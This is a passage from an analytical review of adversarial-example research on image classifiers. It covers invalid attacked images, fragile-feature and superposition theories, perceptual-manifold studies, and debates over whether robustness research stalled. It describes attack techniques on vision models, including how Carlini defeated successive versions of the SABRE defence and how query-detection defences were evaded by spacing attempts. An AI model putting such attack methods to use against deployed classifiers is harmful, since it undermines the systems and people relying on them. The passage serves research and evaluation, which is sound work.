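The corrected score of 79.49% may be too high. AutoAttack looks for any altered image that the network misclassifies, whether or not a person can still recognise it. When it returns an unrecognisable horse, there may be another altered version within the budget that anyone would recognise and the network would still misclassify. Dropping the horse from the test ignores that possibility. Bartoldson and colleagues called for an attack restricted to valid images, which would avoid this problem but would need a reliable way to judge what people see.

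Other weaknesses could push the count of 727 in either direction. People got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong, so some images were hard to read even before the attack. On the other hand, two lucky guesses were enough to make an image valid. All three raters worked on the project, and with so few of them the result could easily shift by a point or two.

Invalid images may affect training as well as testing. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that, after the ten-step attack used in training, looks like something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would still require the network to classify the image as a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues did not measure how common such images are.

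### Images on which robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues compared people with four robust ImageNet networks: a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L. They used a generative model to create 1,008 images from scratch rather than from photographs. Each image was designed to make two of the networks give confident but different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each image by choosing between the two labels with no time limit.

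On the images designed to expose its weaknesses, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

The average across the four networks had to be 50%, because whenever a person agreed with one network in a pair, the other was wrong. The informative result is that no network scored higher than the others. If one of them had matched human perception, it would have scored about 86% and the others less than 50%.

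Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer measure of how such networks differ from people in general, because they were not used to create the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these networks agreed with people more often.

These disagreements do not count against any network on the leaderboard. Adversarial training controls a network's classifications only close to real photographs, and the generated images were not restricted to that region. The disagreements show that a network can become more robust on the benchmark without separating classes where people do. That makes it less surprising that people were misled in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. Robust networks share enough of the features people rely on to mislead them, but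 combine those features differently.

### How much of the gap is a labelling fault

The record network is 26.29 points short of a perfect score on CIFAR-10, and the 727 invalid images account for 7.27 of those points. Another estimate uses the roughly 950 attacked images that the average person got wrong, which amount to 9.5 points. People's accuracy on the clean versions implies that they would have missed some 300 to 400 of these images without the attack, and excluding those lowers the estimate to about 6 points. A reasonable range for the labelling fault is therefore 6 to 10 points, or about a fifth to a little over a third of the gap.

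The other 16 to 20 points are mostly images that people can still recognize but the network gets wrong. The difference on these images is real, though nobody knows how well people would do against an attack aimed at them.

Faulty labels are a poor explanation for the plateau so far. Because of them, the highest score a network can fairly reach may be somewhere between 90% and 94%, but progress slowed when the record was 66%, and the record is now 74%. Faulty labels will matter more if networks get closer to that limit, because the networks will make fewer real errors and because attacks on more robust networks tend to produce changes that people also see.

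## 2019–2026: explanations from what networks learn

Most of the record network's errors under attack are on images people can still recognise, and proofs from geometry alone do not explain them. Some researchers have therefore looked for the cause in what networks learn. They have blamed patterns that predict the class but are easy to change, the way networks represent many patterns with few neurons, and the huge range of images a network assigns to each class.

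### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that small perturbations often change patterns that really do help to classify photographs. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. With the two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is also non-robust, or fragile, if an attacker can reverse that agreement:

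$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over images, and 𝒮 is the set of allowed changes. Ordinary training encourages a network to use every useful feature, fragile or not. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data are fragile in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues asked whether photographs also contain such features.

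Ilyas et al. (2019) altered each CIFAR-10 training image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, to make a standard network assign it a chosen wrong class. They then changed the image's label to that class, so a bird altered towards "cat" still looked like a bird but was labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone, without any defence, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

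| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every bird is labelled "cat", every cat "deer", and so on. A network that learned from the visible animals would label an ordinary cat "deer" and get almost everything wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the alterations. The pattern that caused birds to be classified as cats must also occur in real photographs of cats.

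This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that the ones that learned more from the altered images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for another network.

They then tried to remove the fragile features from the training set. They altered unrelated images until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to them as it did to the originals. Ordinary training on the resulting images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5. Robust accuracy was 29.4% if the images started as noise. On the original images, ordinary training gave 0.0% robust accuracy and adversarial training gave 70.9%. Changing the data provided some robustness, but less than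 half of what adversarial training did.

### The published replies

One objection was that the altered images might contain faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a simple classifier that could use only ten features known to be robust. When trained on the images altered towards random classes, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so visible features did leak into that set. After training on those altered towards fixed classes, it scored 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The 43.7% result from fixed classes is therefore better evidence for fragile features than the 63.3% result from random classes.

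*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the alterations were unnecessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images had 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test images. Wallace saw this as a form of distillation, in which the second network uses the first network's mistakes to recover some of what the first had learned.

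In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) answered that this supports their view. If the first network labels a horse on grass a "frog" because the picture is green, the second can learn that green suggests a frog. That association helps on ordinary images only because green is common in pictures of frogs.

The most important reply was *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran designed an attack that pushes an image towards a wrong class on one network while keeping ten other networks at the right class. At 8/255, it fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. It fooled newly trained networks only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD fooled them 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed classes, a network trained on the new attack's images classified only 2.5% of ordinary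 images correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on PGD images. Networks therefore also have flaws of their own that don't correspond to useful features in photographs.

Nakkiran also built a dataset on which a network can become vulnerable to small perturbations without any fragile features. Each image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9, but a change of 0.01 fooled a network trained until it fitted nearly every label. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law, in which memorising wrong labels makes a network's output change more steeply.

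Engstrom and colleagues agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist and said they had not meant to claim otherwise. They argued that fixing a network's flaws would still leave the fragile features.

Li, Wang and colleagues questioned how useful fragile features are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They trained networks on sets of fragile or robust features using methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, then fitted a simple classifier on top. In the worst case, fragile features gave 31% of the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images, while robust features gave 79%. Li and colleagues concluded that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. But networks on the leaderboard are trained with labels, so these shortcuts could still make them vulnerable.

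They also retested whether removing fragile features from the data makes networks robust. Ordinary training on one such "robust" dataset gave only 12.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, so this method seems to be a poor substitute for adversarial training.

### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, 2022) linked adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 neurons has only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This normally does little harm if most features are absent from any given image.

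Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features. If two of those are fully active, at strength 1, they add 0.2 to "cat", and the network can filter this out by ignoring anything below 0.3. An attacker who raises every feature by 0.1 adds 0.1 to "cat" directly and 0.5 through the overlaps. The total of 0.6 passes the filter, even though the attacker raised each feature only slightly.

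Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They could measure superposition exactly in these networks, and could control it because a network packs in more features when each one is active less often. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, meaning that a small change to the input caused a larger reconstruction error. Adversarial training reduced superposition and roughly halved the average overlap between features.

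The toy experiments therefore show causation in both directions, with one weakness. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often features were active, which also changed the test data. They argued that this should have hidden the effect rather than created it. Superposition was also not the whole explanation, since adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition.

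For real images, they used ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, either normally or against L2 attacks of increasing size. Nobody can count the features in such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. The autoencoders were more accurate on the more robust networks, which suggests that the features overlap less in those networks. Multi-step attacks also increased the number of active items in the last stage from 126 to 351.

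| Test | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy networks | change superposition, through how often features are active | vulnerability changes |
| Toy networks | adversarial training | superposition falls |
| ResNet18 | adversarial training | autoencoder error falls |

The ResNet18 result shows that adversarial training changes how a network represents images, but not that superposition made the original network vulnerable. Adversarial training may discard fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, and so leave fewer features to pack together. Gorton and Lewis acknowledged that they could not control superposition in real networks and so could not measure how much of the vulnerability it causes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also attributes adversarial examples to superposition.

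Superposition cannot be the only cause, because a linear classifier can be vulnerable, as with Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data, and it has no hidden layer where features could overlap. The two accounts are compatible, though. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks learn from mislabelled adversarial images because the attacks activate overlapping combinations of useful features.

### The images a network accepts as a cat

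Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied every image that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images that look like nothing to a person. They called this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class c:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^{D}:\ p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. To sample the set, they started from random noise and changed it step by step to raise the probability of the class, stopping when it passed 90%. They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in:

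$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

λ_j is the variance in direction j. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, but in 20 dimensions it is only about 3.5% further. With few samples this method gives too low a figure in high dimensions.

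| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by a standard WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

Salvatore and colleagues argued that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the image space, so a picture of anything is close to something the network calls a cat. They illustrated this with an ellipsoid that has d dimensions and an effective radius R, placed at random in the image space. The squared L2 distance from a random image to it is about

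$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R\right)^{2}$$

The squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6. This first term is 2 for an ellipsoid with 3,060 dimensions and 470 for one with 250. The second term is the distance that remains when the random image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. In the simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of few dimensions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

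The model gives the right direction but not the right size. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 length of about 7, four times the maximum for an attack at 8/255, so the model does not explain why such small attacks succeed.

Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds that were further from random noise. ImageNet networks followed the same trend. In the 2023 record network, the manifold for deer had a dimension of only 80, measured by participation ratio, and some samples from it looked like real deer, dogs or horses. Samples from high-dimensional manifolds looked like noise.

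### Whether low dimension causes robustness

None of the 18 networks had been trained to lower the dimension, so the correlation does not show that lowering it would make a network robust. Robustness can also rise substantially while the dimension stays high. A network trained with Wong and colleagues' fast adversarial training reached 43.21% robust accuracy, yet its participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

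In principle, low dimension is not necessary for robustness. Robust accuracy depends only on how a network classifies images very close to photographs, while the samples start from noise, far from any photograph. Adding a rule that labels pure noise "cat" to a robust network would raise the measured dimension to nearly 3,072 without changing robust accuracy. It seems more likely that adversarial training makes a network respond less sharply to small changes, which increases robustness and also makes it harder to turn noise into a confident "cat".

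The sampling method probably accounts for much of the high dimension, 3,060. A standard network needs only a small change to noise before it is 90% confident, so its samples are still almost entirely noise. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, with a variance of 1/12, or about 0.08, in each. Salvatore and colleagues found that the variances of the standard networks' samples clustered around 0.1. The high dimension and the short distance from noise are therefore largely the same finding, and do not confirm the theory independently. The finding still matters, because no person would see a cat in those images.

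The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because the estimate of 10 to 20 dimensions covers only pictures that people have taken, not every image they would recognise. A person would still recognise a cat if any of the 3,072 colour values changed slightly, so the set of images that people accept as cats also extends in all 3,072 dimensions.

The 90% threshold could also produce part of the correlation. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, but robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even when they are right. The threshold therefore selects ordinary images for a standard network and unusually clear-cut ones for a robust network. For the 2024 record network, the search failed to reach 90% for horses. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would show how much the fixed threshold contributes to the correlation.

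An earlier study by an overlapping team, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite trend. Networks that were more accurate, or more robust to corrupted images, had higher-dimensional sets of confidently classified images. The study estimated the dimension by searching random slices of the image space for images that the network classified confidently. If a slice with only d dimensions is usually enough to find one, the set has about 3,072 − d dimensions. A standard CIFAR-10 network again had more than 3,000 for every class, so the high figure does not depend only on starting from noise.

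The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because corruption is different from an attack. They show that the link between dimension and robustness depends on what researchers measure and how. Applying the slicing method to Salvatore and colleagues' 18 networks would be a useful check.

### Different limits on adversarial training

If fragile features are the main problem, adversarial training has to discard useful information and learn from what remains. Ilyas and colleagues expected this to require more training examples. The CIFAR-10 results fit that expectation well, since added images improved both clean and robust accuracy. But their account gives no figure for the best accuracy possible without fragile features. They also constructed a case in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training does not find it.

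Gorton and Lewis argue that a robust network has to give up some of the capacity it gains by overlapping features, which is called superposition. If superposition is the main problem, larger networks should help. On CIFAR-10, though, more training images have helped far more than larger networks. Capacity may matter more on ImageNet, where larger networks helped once there was enough data.

Salvatore and colleagues instead expect robustness to remain incomplete until a network's perceptual manifolds are nearly as low-dimensional as natural images. Adversarial training reduces their dimension only indirectly, by controlling the network's outputs near training images. If they are right, training that also controls the outputs far from natural images should improve robustness.

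One experiment that could help separate these explanations would be to train a network without adversarial examples while preventing its features from overlapping. The network should become much more robust if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, and stay vulnerable if the main cause is fragile features in the photographs. This would require a way to control superposition in real networks, which Gorton and Lewis did not have.

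The other experiment is easier. Researchers could train a standard network to give low-confidence predictions on noise, again without adversarial examples, until its perceptual manifolds had as few dimensions as those of a robust network. If AutoAttack still reduced its accuracy to nearly zero, low dimension would be a side effect of robustness, not its cause.

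## 2018–2026: did the field fail, or was the problem hard?

Several researchers have judged the work on small perturbations as a whole. Some think the field chose the wrong problem or worked on it badly, while others think the problem was very hard. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many of the defences described above, has given reasons for both views.

### Few attackers need an invisible change

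Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by what limits them and looked for real products or services that each type might attack. They found compelling examples for every type except attackers who need to make changes too small for people to notice.

| What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to tell the input from the original | no compelling example found |
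| The content must stay the same | a pirated boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but viewers tolerate obvious cropping |
| The input must not look suspicious | a banned person in disguise has to get past a face-recognition camera and human guards |
| The input must carry certain content | spam has to deliver its advertisement |
| Nothing | a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises faces |

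Subtlety would help many of these attackers, for example by delaying discovery, but they don't need it. Defence papers often gave the example of a slightly altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and that the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the network misclassifies one. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this easier. The 2018 record network misclassifies 12.86% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and RobustBench's standard model misclassifies 5.22%. An attacker would therefore need about 8 pictures on average to find an error in the robust network and about 19 in the standard model.

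Robustness to small changes also gave little protection against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity budget. When they altered only the background of each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also fooled it by drawing a line across the digit in a random direction, which took a median of six tries and no knowledge of the network.

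Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but disagreed with part of it. He had helped to develop the fast gradient sign method and thermometer encoding, and his is one of the few published dissents from a developer of defences. He argued that in most cases the total volume of a network's errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other networks. He also defended research on small changes as basic research that might help security later.

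Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the small-perturbation problem as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, not as a description of a real attack, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best defences were trained directly on the kind of attack used in the benchmark, and their robustness did not seem to carry over. AdvXL's later gains against L2 and L1 attacks are more encouraging.

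Both Rando et al. and Croce et al. describe robustness within an Lp budget as necessary but not sufficient. An attacker who can make any change that leaves the picture's content intact can make small ones, so a network that fails against small changes is not safe. This is a good reason to study them, but it applies only to attackers who can find the right small change. Someone who cannot see the network's weights may find a crude sticker easier to use than an exact adjustment to every pixel.

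### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

Carlini gave the bleakest account of the field in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2024), a talk to researchers who work on making AI systems follow human intentions. The organiser's summary, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), and the event page, *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024), both date the event to 21 July 2024. The event page lists the recording under 20 July, but it also lists another talk from the workshop under 25 October, so 21 July is the more reliable date.

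Carlini told the audience that researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on "this one small problem". As evidence, Carlini showed a chart of the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, and said that the trend in 2020 had suggested accuracy would reach about 90% by 2024, but it had levelled off instead.

The leaderboard record gives a similar projection. In 2018 the record network classified 0.8 attacked images correctly for each one it got wrong, and by 2020 the ratio had risen to 1.9. If it had kept growing at the same rate, it would have reached 11.6 by 2024, or about 92% accuracy. It actually reached 2.8, or 73.71%.

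The number of papers is a poor measure of how much effort went into raising that record. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 networks come from only 68 projects, fewer than 1% of nine thousand, and many of those projects were not trying to set a record. The rest of the nine thousand papers probably include attacks, theory, work on other kinds of data, and defences that failed. The flat record is therefore weaker evidence that the field failed than it would be if all nine thousand papers had tried to raise it.

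Before showing the chart, Carlini had played a recorded demonstration of an attack on a defence that had appeared that year at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference. An attack should lower a network's accuracy, but on the demonstration's sample of images, the developers' own attack raised it from 92% to 100%. Carlini added a minus sign to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

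This defense appears to be SABRE, which filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reports breaking the original code and then each of the three revised versions that SABRE's developers released in response. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Version of the code | Why the original attack failed | What Carlini changed in the attack | Accuracy left |
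|---|---|---|---|
| First | it replaced the filter's gradient with a poor estimate | used the real gradient | 0% |
| Second, with rounding of colour values | the rounding step's gradient pointed away from adversarial examples | used an estimate for that step | 0% |
| Third, with rounding to eight levels | the gradient was exactly zero | left out the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
| Fourth, without rounding | following the gradient made the network more accurate | reversed the direction | 4% |

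A single minus sign defeated the fourth version of the code, after three earlier versions had failed. The developers said this version matched their original experiments, but Carlini found that it could not have produced the published results.

The published results already contained clear warnings, including a reported accuracy of about 93% at a perturbation budget of 0.5. That accuracy is impossible, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same grey square. When Carlini gave GPT-4 a picture of the paper and a published checklist for testing defences, then asked what looked wrong in particular places, it identified this error and another. Researchers at a top conference had missed both, four years after AutoAttack appeared.

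SABRE is only one case, and it never affected the confirmed record. Carlini expected the objection that a field should be judged by its best work, and showed the flat curve to answer it. Carlini's view of the field may also be skewed by years spent looking for broken defences. In an interview on Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind* (2025), Carlini estimated having helped to break more image-classifier defences than all other researchers combined.

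### What Carlini conceded

In the same talk, Carlini said that the field might have picked a problem that was too hard. The attacker knows everything about the network and may change any pixel. Defense is harder still because, as Gilmer and colleagues explained, the defender has to commit to a network before the attacker designs images against it. If the attacker had to go first, the defender could collect the attacked images and train on them.

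Carlini's earlier slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), were less bleak. Their answer to whether the field had made zero progress was "Obviously not". Carlini credited researchers with learning how to test defences properly, and was most surprised by the progress in certified robustness on ImageNet. The slides also compared the field with image generation, which had gone from crude pictures in 2014 to convincing photographs in 2022, and with encryption, where the AES standard was "basically perfect" in under six years.

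Comparing robust classification with image generation or cryptography is not entirely fair. A generator needs to produce good pictures most of the time, while a robust classifier has to label an image correctly even after the worst change an attacker can find. Cipher designers can choose any function that is hard to reverse without the key, but a classifier's function also has to agree with people about what photographs show, and nobody can write that function down.

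In the interview, Carlini said that accuracy under attack of 50% to 70% is much better than zero but means little for security, because an attacker can "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". An attacker who starts from four different photographs has about a 70% chance of fooling the record network at least once, assuming the photographs are independent. The network would need a robust accuracy of nearly 99% to hold that chance to 5%. Even if robust accuracy had risen steadily to 90%, an attacker with several tries could still have defeated the network easily.

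### Blaming incentives and standards of proof

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame the goals researchers set themselves. They argue that researchers focused narrowly on improving benchmark numbers, tested with too little rigour, and so proposed quick fixes that only seemed to work. By their count, later attacks defeated more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, often using standard methods that already existed when the defences came out.

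This describes the years before 2020 well, but progress slowed after standard tests arrived. Schwinn and colleagues themselves say that earlier image research had clear objectives, generally reliable attacks and public leaderboards, and they want language model research to adopt all three. They also write that robustness researchers kept to small datasets and networks because the problem was difficult. If so, the small scale was partly a result of the difficulty, not an independent reason for slow progress.

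The criticism of benchmark numbers still has some force after 2020. A reliable test can help researchers reject a worthless defence, but it can't make them try a risky new idea. A group that needs a publishable result may prefer to gain half a point by adjusting adversarial training. The leaderboard contains many such small variations, although we can't tell from it which riskier projects people would otherwise have attempted.

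Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, make almost the opposite complaint. They agree that defences have "stalled", but blame standards that are too strict for defences and too lenient for attacks. In their account, reviewers have seen so many defences fail that they expect a new one to be almost perfect and to withstand future attacks, which gives researchers little reason to work on defences. Meanwhile, reviewers accept attacks that assume unlimited access to a network, without asking how an attacker would get it.

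Eykholt and colleagues would rather protect the whole system around a network. Attackers usually develop an adversarial image through a series of nearly identical queries, which a service could detect. In one experiment, they used PGD to attack an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 100 different images, continuing each attack until the network made a mistake. All 100 attacks succeeded. When they added a detector that compared each query with the previous 50, only 7 attacks succeeded before being caught. With 35 rounds of harmless queries between attempts, 25 succeeded, and Eykholt and colleagues report that nearly all did with longer gaps.

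The proposal by Eykholt and colleagues would help only if the attacker has to develop the adversarial image on the defender's own system. They accept that the network itself must be robust if the attacker arrives with a finished image. Under RobustBench's threat model, attackers have a copy of the network and can prepare the image in private. The proposal could make many real services safer, but it would not raise robust accuracy on the benchmark.

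SABRE was accepted even though its developers had not tried any adaptive attacks, which also counts against the claim that reviewers demand near perfection. Reviewers may be too harsh on some defences and too lenient on others, and neither Eykholt and colleagues nor Carlini measured how often each happens.

### A toy problem that remains unsolved

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, published their position paper in 2025 as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They retitled the 2026 conference version *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. In its abstract, they warn that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress", whereas in the earlier version they said it might fail. The new title is about language models, which they consider harder to secure and test than image classifiers, and doesn't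 imply that robustness on CIFAR-10 never improved.

In both versions, they judge the image problem to be largely unsolved. They also use it as a model of good research, because it is precise enough for people to measure progress and compare methods. They accept two reasons for studying attacks, to protect real systems and to advance scientific understanding, and ask authors to say which one they have in mind. Work on small perturbations is weakly justified as a way to protect real systems, but even a negative result can be useful for scientific understanding.

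Developers of defences have generally been more hopeful, though none seems to have published a full reply to Carlini. The developers of AdvXL blamed the small scale of earlier work, and Bartoldson and colleagues called for better algorithms and a better benchmark. The essay *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* argues that the problem still deserves serious attention and compares it to the wider problem of giving machines human goals. In both cases, a machine can match people extremely well on average and still fail in ways that are almost impossible to find by chance.

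### What each verdict predicts

These verdicts are easier to compare if each has to predict when progress should have slowed and who should have kept making it.

| Verdict | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The problem was unrealistic | little commercial investment throughout | the record runs used little computation by commercial standards, but progress was fast until 2020 |
| Testing was unreliable | faster progress once a standard test existed | the CIFAR-10 record rose 11 points a year before the end of 2020 and 2 a year afterwards |
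| Standards for defences were too strict | slower progress from 2018, when adaptive attacks became more common | the record rose 22 points by 2020 |
| The work was too small in scale | continued gains for groups with more data and computation | large gains on ImageNet, smaller ones on CIFAR-10 |
| The problem was hard | rising costs for each gain, whoever tried | the next point on CIFAR-10 would take about 2.4 times the record's computation |

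The timing counts most clearly against unreliable testing and strict standards as main causes, though either could have had delayed effects. For example, strict reviewing may have driven people away only after several years, which would fit the leaderboard's lack of entries since 2024. But the gap would fit equally well if researchers had moved to language models, as Rando and colleagues report.

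The problem's lack of realism cannot by itself explain why progress levelled off when it did, because the problem was just as unrealistic in 2018 as in 2022. It could explain why so few companies paid for larger experiments once the cheap improvements had run out. Eykholt and colleagues cite surveys in which people who build machine-learning systems were often unaware of these attacks or unconcerned about them. They also cite a study of a deployed phishing detector, where real attackers blurred and cropped images or misspelled words but used none of the published methods. A company that sees only such attacks has little reason to spend millions on Lp robustness.

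University researchers set the robustness records of 2018 and 2019. DeepMind researchers set those of 2020 and 2021, and a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with some of the world's fastest computers, set the 2024 record. The gains of 2023 relied on an image generator that researchers at the chip company Nvidia had developed for other purposes. This fits the view that progress came to depend on large computers and on advances from outside the field. It also fits the view that the problem was hard, since further progress takes more resources once the easy gains are gone.

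Scale and difficulty are therefore hard to separate, but ImageNet offers a partial test of whether robust classification is equally hard everywhere. Larger experiments helped more there than on CIFAR-10. AdvXL beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points with about 12 times the computation, while the 2024 CIFAR-10 record gained 3 points over Wang and colleagues' 2023 network with nearly seven times the computation. The perturbations allowed on ImageNet are only half as large, and AdvXL trained on hundreds of millions of real photographs. The comparison suggests that much of the difficulty on CIFAR-10 comes from learning to resist a large perturbation with only 50,000 real photographs.

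Calling a problem hard can also become an excuse, because people can say it of any unsolved problem. The claim would be wrong here if someone reached, say, 90% robust accuracy with only the original training images and ordinary computing power. Researchers have overlooked simple improvements before, such as early stopping and stronger weight decay. Since 2022, however, the best result with only the original images has barely improved. A hard problem would explain this, but it could also mean that everyone has been trying similar ideas.

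### Three meanings of failure

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "failure" to mean different things. If it means that nobody has solved the problem, the field has failed so far. The record-holding network still misclassifies more than a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images, and it remains far from reliable even when the images that people can no longer recognise are excluded. Carlini, Rando and colleagues, and the developers of the best defences all agree that the problem is unsolved.

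The field made progress after 2018, so it did not fail outright. Confirmed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 30 points between 2018 and 2024, and the ImageNet record rose by about 33 points between 2020 and 2024. Certified accuracy also improved. Carlini's phrase "very limited progress" fairly describes CIFAR-10 after 2020, but not the whole period since 2013, when the best networks had essentially no robustness to these attacks.

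The hardest charge to judge is that researchers used their effort poorly. They clearly wasted some of it. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 broken defences by mid-2018, Schwinn and colleagues later counted more than 50, and SABRE repeated mistakes that published guidelines already warned about. But the people who broke these defences did not choose them at random, and 50 is few beside thousands of papers, so nobody knows what share of the untested defences would survive. Researchers also learned from the failed defences how to test later ones, so the work on them was not a complete loss.

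A fair judgment also has to compare what researchers did with what they could have done instead. Gilmer and colleagues' advice to study more likely attacks was probably sound for real services even in 2018. For the benchmark itself, the most plausible missed opportunity was working at a larger scale. A few groups showed that faster progress was possible on ImageNet, but nobody has yet shown that using the same effort differently would have produced much better results on CIFAR-10.
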